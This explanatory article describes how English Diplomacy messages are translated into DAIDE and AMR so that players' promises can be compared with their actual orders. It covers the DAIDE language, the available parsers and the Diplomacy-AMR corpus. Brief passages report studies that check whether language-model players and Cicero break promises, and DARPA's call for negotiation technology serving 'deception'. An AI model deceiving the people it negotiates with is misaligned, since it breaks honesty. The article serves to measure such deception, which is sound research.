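# Semantic parsing of English Diplomacy messages into formal representations

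## Diplomacy messages, orders and the task of comparing them

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. Before every turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private and in whatever words they like. They then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at once. In this game, semantic parsing means translating the negotiation messages, which players call press, from English into a formal notation so that a program can compare what a player told an ally with what that player then ordered. Researchers have mainly used the message language of the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) and Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph.

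Diplomacy suits this work because all moves become public at the end of each turn, as Peskov, Cheng and colleagues explain in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). Somebody who suspects a lie in ordinary life seldom gets such a complete record of what the speaker did next. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which France believed Italy would send its army from Tyrolia to Munich, and as a result lost first Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. The program in that paper is meant to make a player pause over such an offer. It has to give its warning before the orders come in, so it works from predicted play. Comparing the messages with the real orders afterwards measures how far a player kept their word.

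The same measurement can be made on machine players. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play whole games, negotiating in free text and submitting orders in standard notation, and checked the models' promises against the orders that followed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared human players with Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta introduced in 2022. The example used throughout the sections below comes from their paper.

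### The rules

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Players go by the names of their countries, so "England wrote to Germany" means that one player wrote to another. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the draw for countries is the only luck in the game. Thirty-four provinces contain supply centres. A power may keep one unit for each centre it controls, and wins if it controls 18.

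Armies occupy land provinces, and fleets occupy seas and coasts. All units are equally strong, and a province has room for only one. If two units try to enter the same province without help, neither gets in. A lone unit therefore cannot push another out. Players start with three units each (four for Russia) and need help from other players to make much progress.

A turn covers half a year, Spring or Fall. At the table the players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They may say anything, and no agreement binds them, even a written one. Each unit then receives one of four orders. Researchers usually print the province codes in capitals:

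| Order | Notation | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | F LON H | The fleet in London stays where it is |
| Move | A PAR - BUR | The army in Paris moves to Burgundy, attacking any unit there |
| Support | A PAR S A MAR - BUR | The army in Paris stays put and adds its strength to the army moving from Marseilles to Burgundy |
| Convoy | F NTH C A LON - NWY | The fleet in the North Sea carries the army in London to Norway |

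Support orders give players a reason to negotiate. A player can support another player's unit, but the support order has to match the supported move exactly. In one of the rulebook's examples, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich in its move to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support fails, and it does not convert into support for holding in place. A player who controls both armies only has to write matching orders, but two players need to agree beforehand on the unit, its location and its destination, which is why so many messages resemble draft orders.

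A false statement can do damage even when no support orders are involved. In another of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player tells Germany that he will move his army out of Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany wastes two orders, because its army in Berlin cannot enter Prussia and so its fleet in Kiel cannot enter Berlin.

### Orders a program can read, and messages it cannot

Programs have read Diplomacy orders for decades. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Syntax for Orders* (1991) sets out the grammar for the Judge, which the Njudge Project's *The njudge Diplomacy™ Adjudicator* describes as an automated program for online play. A player could write a move with a dash, an arrow or one of five variants of "move". There were five ways to write a hold and three to write a support. The unit type was optional, because only one unit can occupy a province at a time. The Judge also accepted conditional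 orders. Each condition could test only whether a unit of a given power and type was in a given province, but players could combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

The results of orders are just as strictly defined. The documentation for a widely used Python Diplomacy engine lists six codes for what can go wrong with an order in a movement phase, including "bounce", "cut" and "void". Programmers share a set of test cases to check that their software resolves orders correctly, and webDiplomacy's *After 15 years, version 3.0 of the DATC!* compares compliance with them to the voltage of a wall outlet. If an order breaks the rules, the unit holds.

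Press, the messages players send each other, lacks the formal structure of orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues find that most messages discuss past, current or future turns, negotiate alliances, or share news about third parties, with a little small talk. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their lie detectors, messages averaged about 21 words. One player's friendly opening, "letting you know the embassy is open", contains no unit, province or date.

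Messages from language models often look closer to order notation, with unit codes and capitals, but the resemblance can be misleading. In the samples printed in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one player demands that a fleet "return to HOL or KIE" and another guarantees that "no French units will ever move into BURGUNDY or PRUSSIA". An order sends one unit to one place on one turn, so no order corresponds to "or" or "ever". Messages can also avoid orders altogether. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) reports games of Welfare Diplomacy, a variant, in which players exchange private messages without revealing order-level details. Comparing those messages with single orders would produce very few matches.

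### England's offer to Germany

In the running example, England wrote to Germany, "You can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn", and added, "I will support you there." STP is St Petersburg and SWE is Sweden.

An experienced player would see what to do with this message, but most of the order is missing, so a program would not. Wongkamjan and colleagues gave their annotators, who wrote out the formal meaning of each message by hand, the name of the message's author, the season and the state of the board. With the board in view, the annotators could work out that England's fleet in Norway would support Germany's fleet in Skagerrak, the strait to the south, into Sweden. In order notation, England's order is F NWY S F SKA - SWE, and Germany's is F SKA - SWE.

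England's order has six elements: a unit type, the unit's location, the S for support, a second unit type, a second location and a destination. The message gives two of them, the support and (if "there" means Sweden) the destination, and the other four come from the map.

For the orders now due, "there" most sensibly means Sweden. The word could also mean St Petersburg, which borders Norway, so England's fleet could support an attack on it. But a German fleet still in Skagerrak cannot attack St Petersburg this turn. Sweden and St Petersburg do not touch, and in the rulebook's sample game a Russian fleet needs two moves to get from one to the other, by way of the Gulf of Bothnia. England may still have had later turns in mind. The timing is also unclear, because Wongkamjan and colleagues print the sentence once with "next turn" and once with "this turn". With "next turn", England might be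 offering to protect a German fleet that has already arrived in Sweden, which would be a different order, given a turn later.

### Semantic parsing and illocutionary force

A semantic parser is a program that turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, called a logical form. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) defines the field as producing logical forms that a computer can easily execute on a store of knowledge. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?" The parser maps this question to max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), the largest member of the set of primes below ten. A separate component, the executor, then computes the answer, 7, so the parser can translate the question without information about which numbers are prime.

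A logical form need not contain everything in the sentence. For a flight-booking system, Liang reduces "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland" to a flight from Boston to Portland, leaving out the speaker's wish and current location because the system doesn't need them. Diplomacy researchers similarly reduce a message to a set of proposed or stated orders. The flight system acts on the logical form, but in Diplomacy the action is left to a player, who may not intend to carry it out, and the program only checks whether it happened.

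Reducing a message to an action leaves open whether the writer was, for example, asserting that it would happen, requesting it or promising it. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this aspect of an utterance its illocutionary force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat with the same content.

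England can suggest that Germany's fleet move from Skagerrak to Sweden, Germany can promise it, France can ask about it and Russia can warn against it. All four messages contain the order F SKA - SWE, but only the promise commits Germany to it. England's own "I will support you there" is ambiguous. It could be a promise, an offer that depends on Germany's answer, or a prediction of what England will do. A promise can also be insincere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise.

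### From message to verdict

A program parses a message, completes it, compares it and judges it, and each of these four stages can fail in a different way.

Parsing converts the English message into a logical form, here something like "England supports Germany into Sweden". The parser could link "there" to the wrong province or drop the "if". It could also find an action in a message that contains none.

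Completing an order means using the board position to fill in what the message leaves out. This is easy when only one unit fits. But if Germany had a unit in Denmark as well as the fleet in Skagerrak, either could reach Sweden in one turn, and England's message would fit two different orders. The program would have to guess which unit England meant or leave the unit blank.

The comparison is between the completed order and the sender's final orders, those in place when the turn ends. It must use the turn the message refers to, or a promise about next spring will look broken this autumn. It must also use the orders themselves, not their results. If England orders the support and a Russian attack on Norway cuts it, England has done what it said. Finding out whether a message changed the recipient's mind also requires the recipient's initial intent, which is the set of orders planned before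 the turn's negotiation began. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their human players to enter it.

Judging means deciding whether a mismatch between a message and the orders shows dishonesty. The broken-commitment check used by Wongkamjan and colleagues flags a message when the action the sender committed to is missing from the final orders. The missing order alone doesn't show that the sender lied. The sender may have changed plans, or the recipient may have turned the offer down. The sender may also have written the wrong province by accident, and the rulebook holds players to a mistaken order as long as it is legal. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out, however, that a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be lying. Peskov and colleagues had senders label their own messages as true or false when sending them, because outsiders cannot reliably see an intention to deceive.

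Such a program can be judged by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose that 10 messages out of 1,000 break a commitment, and that a program flags 20 messages, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because a program that never flagged anything would still be right about 990 of the 1,000 messages. Real Diplomacy messages have a similar imbalance. In the set that Peskov and colleagues collected, senders marked about five per cent of messages as lies.

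Flagging more messages tends to raise recall and lower precision, and the right balance depends on what the flags are for. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues aim for recall because a flag only prompts a player to look twice at an offer. Measuring how often a language model breaks its promises requires higher precision, because each false alarm is counted as a broken promise.

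## Translating messages into DAIDE

Hobbyists began work on the Diplomacy AI Development Environment in 2002 so that programs could play each other and human opponents without someone typing in their orders. David Norman, in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project*, describes the message language as built for software to handle rather than for people to use. He wrote that at its top level, players could discuss most things they can discuss in plain English.

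DAIDE requires every order to be complete, but players seldom write complete orders. This is a more basic difficulty than vocabulary in translating English press into DAIDE.

### Units, orders and arrangements

Each word in DAIDE is a three-letter token, and *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) specifies the order of the tokens. A unit is written as a power, a type and a province, so GER FLT SKA is the German fleet in Skagerrak. An army is AMY. Ordinary order notation omits the power because players write orders only for their own units, but DAIDE requires it, so F SKA - SWE becomes (GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE, where MTO means "move to". HLD, SUP and CVY mean hold, support and convoy.

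The translator must write a destination with more than one coast differently in move and support orders. St Petersburg has two coasts, and an order moving a fleet there must specify one, as in (ENG FLT BAR) MTO (STP NCS), a move from the Barents Sea to the north coast. An order supporting that move must leave the coast out, as in (ENG FLT NWY) SUP (ENG FLT BAR) MTO STP.

A player cannot send another player a bare order. The order first goes into an "arrangement", the term for whatever the players are negotiating about, and the arrangement goes into a message such as a proposal, PRP. The language has numbered levels, each containing all the lower ones, so that organisers can run games in which simple programs are not out of their depth. These are the tokens a translator needs most:

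| Tokens | Level | Meaning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 10 | Peace between the listed powers | Continuously |
| ALY ... VSS | 10 | Alliance of the first list of powers against the second | Continuously |
| XDO | 20 | A particular unit receives a particular order | The next turn that allows such an order |
| DMZ | 20 | The listed powers stay out of the listed provinces | Continuously |
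| AND, ORR | 30 | All of several arrangements, or at least one of them | As for each part |
| SCD | 40 | A division of supply centres between powers | Long term |
| OCC | 40 | A power places a unit in a province | Long term |
| FOR | 90 | Limits an arrangement to one turn or a range of turns | The turns named |
| IFF ... THN | 100 | Makes a message depend on a condition | As for the message |

The levels continue to 130, with tokens for favours, forwarded messages and requests for explanations. The next level is 8000, which allows any string of text, so messages at that level need no translation.

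### England's offer in DAIDE

England told Germany, "You can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn", and "I will support you there." Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators read this as support for a German move to Sweden, which in DAIDE becomes:

```
PRP (AND (XDO ((GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))
         (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE)))
```

| Tokens | Meaning | Where the translator finds them |
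|---|---|---|
| PRP | England proposes what follows | Implied by the offer |
| AND | Both orders, as a package | Implied by putting the sentences together |
| XDO | An order that Germany will give | Implied by "if you're in SWE" |
| GER | Germany | "you", and the recipient's name |
| FLT SKA | The fleet in Skagerrak | The board |
| MTO SWE | moves to Sweden | "in SWE" |
| XDO | An order that England will give | "will" |
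| ENG | England | "I", and the sender's name |
| FLT NWY | The fleet in Norway | The board |
| SUP | supports | "support" |
| GER | Germany | "you", and the recipient's name |
| FLT SKA | The fleet in Skagerrak | The board |
| MTO SWE | moving to Sweden | "there" |

Six of the 18 tokens come only from the board. The pronouns are easier to resolve because the server attaches the sender's and recipients' names to every message.

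Some of the other tokens are guesses about England's intent. PRP could be replaced by other openings, such as INS for insisting or FCT for stating a fact, which would commit England differently. AND is also a little too strong, because it requires Germany to accept or reject the two orders as a group, whereas the English message leaves Germany free to move to Sweden without answering.

The translation has also dropped St Petersburg, Russia and the word "if". To restore them, the translator needs level 100. Suppose England is writing in Spring 1902, so that "next turn" is Fall 1902. One attempt at the first sentence would be:

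```
IFF (FOR (FAL 1902) (OCC (GER FLT SWE)))
THN (PRP (SCD (GER STP)))
```

The DAIDE version means roughly that, if Germany has a fleet in Sweden in Fall 1902, England proposes that Germany should get St Petersburg. This is well-formed, but England only said that Germany "can" take the province. DAIDE has no press token for "can", so the translation turns a remark about an opportunity into a proposal for dividing supply centres. SCD also has no place for the power losing the centre, so "from Russia" is lost. Writing the capture as an order would not help, because no single move gets a fleet from Sweden to St Petersburg.

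The "if" might extend to the second sentence too, with England supporting Germany only if Germany makes the move. DAIDE can express that:

```
IFF (XDO ((GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))
THN (FCT (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE)))
```

If England instead means to protect a German fleet already in Sweden, the support needs a date and has no move in it:

```
PRP (FOR (FAL 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT SWE))))
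```

DAIDE works well for bargains that the players have already worked out in detail. The specification's example of a conditional uses the same English fleet. England proposes to support a Russian fleet into Sweden if Russia does not build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, and otherwise insists on supporting a German one. The example specifies every unit, province and date. A translator working from England's two sentences must first decide which bargain England meant.

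### Messages of increasing difficulty

A peace offer is among the simplest messages to translate. If England writes "Shall we have peace?" to France, the message becomes PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)). The translation is complete because PCE takes only a list of powers.

The drawback is that PCE means very little by itself. The specification describes its own definition as vague, so each programmer has to decide what breaks the peace. *Coding Press* (2013), the programming notes for a bot called Albert, lists the acts that Albert treats as a breach. These include moving into a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres, or into one that borders only Albert's own centres, as Wales does for England. A human who wrote "peace" may have meant to rule out different acts.

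A demilitarised zone is slightly harder to translate. In one of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues collected, Germany asked France, "Also, can we keep Burgundy clear?" and France answered, "Yes, we can do that." The natural translation of the question is PRP (DMZ (FRA GER) (BUR)). A reply in DAIDE has to repeat the message it answers, so France's answer becomes YES (PRP (DMZ (FRA GER) (BUR))). The translator therefore needs the previous message as well as the current one.

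This DMZ is probably broader than what the players promised. It lasts until they cancel or replace it, and it also bars them from retreating into Burgundy or supporting anyone else's move there. The English message has no date, but if Germany was thinking only of the coming turn, the translator should put FOR and a date around the DMZ, which moves the message from level 20 to level 90.

The next message, also from Wongkamjan and colleagues, is "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania". To bump is to move into a province so that another unit bounces off. The province codes are RUM and BUL, but the order also needs an owner and a unit type, which a translator with access to the board can look up. If the unit is a Russian army, the order is (RUS AMY RUM) MTO BUL. A Russian fleet also needs a coast and can reach only the eastern one, so the order is (RUS FLT RUM) MTO (BUL ECS). Without the board,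 the translator has to invent a power and a unit type to produce an order.

Even the right order doesn't convey that the writer wants the move to fail. DAIDE has a token for a bounce, BNC, but only the server uses it, to report results after the turn. In press, an attempt to bounce in Bulgaria therefore looks identical to a serious attempt to take it.

"I'm moving to Brest", which Austria wrote to Italy, is worse, because now the starting point is missing. The board settles the matter if only one Austrian unit can reach Brest. With armies in both Paris and Gascony, a translator has three options, all of them flawed:

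- It can pick one army, and will sometimes be wrong.
- It can list both orders under ORR. That covers the true one, but a definite statement has become a choice between two moves.
- It can use OCC, the one arrangement that accepts UNT, a token for a unit of any type. FOR (SPR 1905) (OCC (AUS UNT BRE)) needs no starting point, but it describes where a unit ends up. If Austria orders the move and bounces, Austria has kept its word and the translation is false.

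An alliance offer can omit information that DAIDE requires and that the board position can't supply. Turkey told Italy that the two of them made the strongest alliance in the game and asked, "would you be interested in working together". DAIDE's alliance arrangement requires a list of allies and a list of enemies, and neither may be empty, but Turkey named no enemy. The translator could use PCE (peace), which is weaker than what Turkey offered, or list all five other powers as enemies, which is absurd. Austria would be a good guess, since Italy wrote of working "against austria" in its reply, but choosing it would put Italy's words into Turkey's message.

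Italy's reply also includes the condition "As long as you don't build too many fleets". DAIDE can express a ban on a named build in a named port, and from level 50 the CHO token can set a maximum number of items from a list. The translator would still have to decide how many fleets are too many.

Wongkamjan and colleagues contrast DAIDE's rigid positions with AMR, where most of them are optional. Their annotators could record the move without naming the owner of the unit in Romania.

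### People and bots negotiating in DAIDE

In Burgess's *Diplomacy World Interview with David Norman*, Norman describes a full game between seven people who could negotiate only in DAIDE. They did not have to learn the tokens, because a program called the Mapper let them build each message from a menu of English phrases, converted it into DAIDE, and turned it back into English for the recipient.

The players found several problems, mostly questions they could ask but could not answer as they wanted. Norman thought the same menus could work in French or German, so that players without a common language could negotiate. The players' experience is good evidence that people can conduct a game within DAIDE's limits. It is much weaker evidence about translating free English, because the players did the hard part themselves when they chose from the menus, deciding which unit was moving and against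 whom an alliance was directed.

At the time of the interview, seven of the ten DAIDE bots could not negotiate at all. The other three could handle only the language's two lowest levels of press, which cover alliances and specific orders. Norman explained that most programmers wanted their bot to play well without negotiating before adding the ability to negotiate.

Albert, which Norman called the best of them, later went further. According to its release notes, *Albert v6.0 Date (Mar 2013)* (2013), version 5.0 could discuss peace, version 5.9 added AND and ORR, and version 6.0 added order proposals with XDO. That gave Albert all the tokens in the simple version of England's offer, but it did not have FOR or IFF, so it could not express the conditional versions.

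A translator writing for such a bot must keep to the right level. If England sent its AND proposal in a level 20 game, the server would return the message marked HUH, with the token ERR inserted just before AND to show where the error began. A bot can send the same kind of reply to another player. *Coding Press* explains that Albert treats any HUH as a rejection and does not look for the ERR, so it would mistake a complaint about its grammar for a refusal of its offer.

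### Parsers that read DAIDE

DAIDE got new users when the US defence research agency DARPA funded SHADE, a programme on automated negotiation in Diplomacy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence* reports that proposals had to include developing a formal language for negotiating contracts. Seven teams took part, and Cunningham reports in *Game Night* that communication between humans and bots was their biggest challenge. One of the teams was the University of Maryland's *ALLAN*, and the names of the two public DAIDE parsers refer to this work.

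SHADE-AI's *DAIDE++* (package name daidepp) covers all levels up to 130. It turns a DAIDE string into an object from which other software can read, for example, the list of allies, and it raises an error if the string is malformed or contains an unknown token. ALLAN-DIP's *DAIDE*, which its owners archived in March 2024, does the same for the order-related parts of levels 0 to 30. It supports every token in England's proposal but not PCE, so it can't parse the much simpler peace offer.

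Neither program reads English, but a translator can use them to check its output. This is useful because even people who know DAIDE well make syntax errors. One sample proposal in *Coding Press* is missing a closing bracket, and the specification's example of nested alternatives leaves out the XDO that its formal grammar requires. The daidepp parser also puts powers into alphabetical order, so ALY (GER FRA) becomes ALY (FRA GER). When translations are scored against a reference, a harmless difference in order would then not count as a mistake.

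A string can parse without being a good translation or even making sense. The first example in SHADE-AI's documentation proposes solo victories for England, Germany and Russia in the same game, though only one power can win solo. ALLAN-DIP's example orders two units called FFF FFF FFF to hold. Both strings parse, and England's offer would still parse if the translator changed Skagerrak to Denmark or gave Spain as the German fleet's destination.

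Checking translations against the board would catch some of these errors. The DAIDE server already checks submitted orders this way, with codes such as NSU ("no such unit") and FAR (destination not adjacent). A translator that ran the same tests on its output could reject the fleet's move to Spain. It would still accept any legal order that England did not mean, such as support for a German army in Denmark, if Germany had one there.

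### English-to-DAIDE translators

Only one public program seems to translate English into DAIDE, and nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for it or for any other. The program, *diplomacy translation*, prompts an OpenAI language model through a function called toDAIDE. According to its documentation, the model sometimes produces no translation, repeats part of the prompt, or writes DAIDE unrelated to the English.

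The developers blame part of this on their data. One of their five annotation files contains fewer than 600 complete DAIDE messages, and most of those fail the daidepp parser. A message may fail only because it is missing an XDO, so a failure doesn't show that the annotators misunderstood the English. The developers also warn that the English in their human games does not always match the DAIDE beside it. This is a more serious problem for measuring accuracy, because a correct translation could disagree with the reference.

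The documentation's sample sentence is "Can your army in Warsaw support my army in Ukraine?" This is unusually explicit for a Diplomacy message because it names both unit types and both provinces. If Austria were writing to Russia, the translation would be PRP (XDO ((RUS AMY WAR) SUP (AUS AMY UKR))). But the sample call gives the function only the sentence and a setting for the model's randomness, without the names of the sender and recipient. DAIDE requires a power for each unit, so the model has to guess which powers "your" and "my" refer to.

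## The annotated corpus of Diplomacy messages in AMR

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) lets an annotator leave out any part of an order that a message omits, whereas a translator working in DAIDE has to invent it. Wongkamjan and colleagues used this flexibility to build the Diplomacy-AMR corpus, which pairs 8,878 utterances from games between people with handmade AMR graphs. The utterances range from one word to several sentences.

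### How AMR works

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) introduced AMR for English. AMR represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as "boy", and labelled arrows show how they relate. One concept, usually the main focus of the sentence, is the root, and the others connect to it directly or through other concepts.

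People usually write the graph as indented text. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, a collection of 59,255 English sentences with their graphs, explains the format with the sentence "the boy wants to go". Its graph looks like this:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-02
      :ARG0 b))
```

The letter before each slash is a variable, a short name for one thing or event. The number in want-01 identifies a sense of "want" in PropBank, a dictionary of English predicates. Each sense has an entry, called a frame, that numbers its participants. In want-01, :ARG0 is whoever wants something and :ARG1 is what they want. The meaning of each number depends on the frame, although :ARG0 is generally the one who acts.

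The variable b appears twice because the boy is both the one who wants and the one who would go. AMR reuses a variable to show that two parts of a sentence refer to the same person or thing, whether the English uses a pronoun or leaves the reference unstated.

AMR gives the same graph to sentences that differ only in wording, such as "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine". Annotators don't have to show which word each part of the graph came from, which makes annotation very fast, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium. This also suits Diplomacy, where an annotator may want to write "Austria" for "I", or add a province that the message never mentions.

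### England's offer as a graph

England's message to Germany was "You can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn", followed by "I will support you there." Under ordinary AMR conventions, with country names in place of the pronouns, an annotator could write it like this:

```
(m / multi-sentence
   :snt1 (p / possible-01
      :ARG1 (s / steal-01
         :ARG0 (g / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Germany"))
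         :ARG1 (t / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "St" :op2 "Petersburg"))
         :ARG2 (r / country :name (n3 / name :op1 "Russia")))
      :condition (b / be-located-at-91
         :ARG1 g
         :ARG2 (w / province :name (n4 / name :op1 "Sweden"))
         :time (x / turn :mod (y / next))))
   :snt2 (u / support-01
      :ARG0 (e / country :name (n5 / name :op1 "England"))
      :ARG1 g
      :location w))
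```

AMR can represent three things that caused trouble in DAIDE. "Can" is possible-01, "if" is :condition, and "from Russia" is the :ARG2 of steal-01, the party who loses the stolen thing. "There" is replaced by w, the variable for Sweden. An annotator who thought England meant St Petersburg would write t instead. "Will" is omitted because AMR does not mark tense.

This graph stays close to the English, so it contains no fleets and a program could not match it with an order. Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators went further and used the board to work out which fleets England meant. As a graph, their reading would be roughly:

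```
(s / support-01
   :ARG0 (f / fleet
      :mod (e / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "England"))
      :location (p / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Norway")))
   :ARG1 (m / move-01
      :ARG1 (f2 / fleet
         :mod (g / country :name (n3 / name :op1 "Germany"))
         :location (k / province :name (n4 / name :op1 "Skagerrak")))
      :ARG2 (w / province :name (n5 / name :op1 "Sweden"))))
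```

A program can convert this annotation into F NWY S F SKA - SWE without guessing, because the annotator has already made the necessary guesses.

### The messages and their lie labels

Before the main annotation, Diplomacy experts practised on sentences from the collection that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020. Wongkamjan and colleagues later divided the finished corpus by the games in that collection, so most or all of its 8,878 utterances appear to come from there.

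The collection contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, some of which lasted a month. Players exchanged messages through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot sent each message only after the sender had marked it as true or as a lie, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. Peskov and colleagues told the players that a liar typically says something they know to be false in an attempt to deceive. A message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie.

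Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, and the player whose lies were believed most often earned another $10. Peskov and colleagues kept this bonus small so that nobody would mark everything as a lie. In the nine games they used to train their lie detectors, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies. Recipients suspected 566 messages, often different ones from those the senders had marked.

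The University of Maryland's download page, *Diplomacy*, includes a sample conversation between Russia and Turkey. In Spring 1901, Russia proposes an alliance. Turkey suggests a demilitarised zone in the Black Sea, and Russia answers, "Sounds good lets call a dmz in the black sea". Russia marks both of its messages as lies, and Turkey believes both. By Fall 1902, Turkey is asking Russia to take its fleet out of the Black Sea. Russia apologises for missing the message, says it will leave this turn, and marks its reply as true.

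An AMR graph of Russia's answer would describe a demilitarised Black Sea whether or not Russia meant it. The lie label applies to a whole message and does not identify the false part. Russia's opening message, for example, contains a greeting, an offer of alliance and a question about the board, and readers have to infer which part is the lie, presumably the offer.

The records on the download page include each message's sender, recipient, season, year and score, but not the unit positions, which an annotator needs for a message like England's.

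### The annotators and their dictionary

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave their annotators a map of the units' positions when one was available. They thank Tess Wood for training the annotators and Sarah Mosher for the annotations.

The annotators worked from a Diplomacy appendix to the general AMR dictionary. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, each entry has a concept, the English words annotators should map to it, examples, notes and any matching DAIDE code. For example, the entry for betray-01 covers "betray", "stab", "traitor" and "treason". In Diplomacy a "stab" is a betrayal, and without this entry an annotator who didn't play the game might have looked for a frame for stabbing with a knife.

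Some concepts have direct DAIDE equivalents: ally-01, build-01, move-01 and transport-01, the last of these for convoys. After studying what players wrote, the team added others that DAIDE lacks:

- attack-01, defend-01, prevent-01 and threaten-01 for hostile or protective acts
- betray-01 and lie-08 for bad faith
- tell-01 and warn-01 for passing on information
- expect-01 and fear-01 for what a player thinks is coming
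- possible-01 and have-03, along with ways to describe gaining, holding or losing a province

They also included the roles :condition and :purpose. An annotator can use :purpose to give the reason for a move, such as keeping a neighbour out of Burgundy. Most of these concepts and roles were missing from DAIDE but already existed in general AMR, as possible-01 did. The work was in deciding which parts of AMR's very large vocabulary mattered in Diplomacy.

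The dictionary also maps slang and plain English to the same concepts. The annotator uses attack-01 for "take you out" in "Russia is planning to take you out as soon as possible". This is enough to record a warning about Russia, but attack-01 does not correspond to any one order, because an attack could involve several units moving to several provinces.

The AMR annotation software includes a Checker, which automatically tests for badly formed or inconsistent graphs. Wongkamjan and colleagues added tests for Diplomacy. For example, if a player plans to build a fleet in Kiel, the annotator must attach Kiel to build-01 rather than to the fleet. Without this rule, two annotators who understood the message the same way could produce different graphs, and a parser trained on their work would learn both patterns. The Checker cannot verify that the player meant Kiel.

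The US defence research agency, DARPA, funded the work through SHADE (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement), its programme on negotiation in Diplomacy. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2021) asked for technologies that understand nuanced communication and use it to improve "strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". Cunningham reports that the programme ran for 18 months and ended with a tournament between two people and five bots.

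Wongkamjan and colleagues credit two DARPA agreements without naming the programme, but six of the paper's nine authors are on the University of Maryland's team page for ALLAN, its SHADE project. ALLAN stands for Agents Learning Lying And Negotiation, according to the Information Sciences Institute's *Completed Projects* page, which also shows that DARPA had earlier helped pay for the AMR Editor and the first large set of AMR annotations.

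### Graphs with missing parts

Wongkamjan and colleagues print two graphs to show what an incomplete annotation looks like. Austria had written to Italy, "Let's work on our plan, I'm moving to Brest". With the variables renamed, the graph is:

```
(m / move-01
   :ARG1 (u / unit
      :mod (a / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Austria")))
   :ARG2 (b / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Brest")))
```

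The other message was "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania":

```
(m / move-01
   :ARG1 (u / unit
      :location (r / province :name (n1 / name :op1 "Romania")))
   :ARG2 (b / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Bulgaria")))
```

A move order in DAIDE needs four pieces of information, and each of these graphs has two of them:

| Message | Owner | Unit type | Location | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
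| "I'm moving to Brest" | Austria | missing | missing | Brest |
| "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania" | missing | missing | Romania | Bulgaria |

AMR can represent incomplete orders because each piece of information has its own label. An annotator can leave out :location without changing the meaning of the rest of the graph, and can use the general concept "unit" when the sender hasn't said whether a unit is an army or a fleet.

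AMR also lets an annotator record who made a proposal and to whom, which a DAIDE arrangement cannot express. The annotator can also record an agreement without specifying what was agreed to. For France's "Yes, we can do that", agree-01 with France as its :ARG0 is a valid graph, whereas DAIDE requires a copy of Germany's proposal.

However, a missing :location looks the same whether the player was vague, the map was unavailable or the annotator forgot. The printed examples are puzzling because the annotator of the Brest message used the sender's name to fill in Austria but did not use the map to fill in the province, whereas the annotators of England's offer worked out both fleets. The annotation of the Bulgaria message omits even the owner, perhaps because "just bumping" has no subject and could describe somebody else's unit. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not explain when annotators should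 fill a gap and when they should leave it.

Like the DAIDE version, the Bulgaria graph does not record that the player wants a bounce. AMR can express this with prevent-01 under :purpose, but the annotator chose to record less.

### How much of the corpus could be compared with orders

About half of the utterances have an empty graph, which means that the annotators found no game action in them. Most of the others are underspecified, meaning that they lack something an order needs. The shares below follow from the counts in Wongkamjan and colleagues:

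| Annotation | Utterances | Share of corpus | What a program would need before comparing it with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 4,412 | 49.7% | There is nothing to compare |
| Full information | 598 | 6.7% | Nothing more |
| Unit's type, location or owner missing | 3,306 | 37.2% | Usually the board |
| Agreement without an object | 562 | 6.3% | The proposal that the player agreed to |

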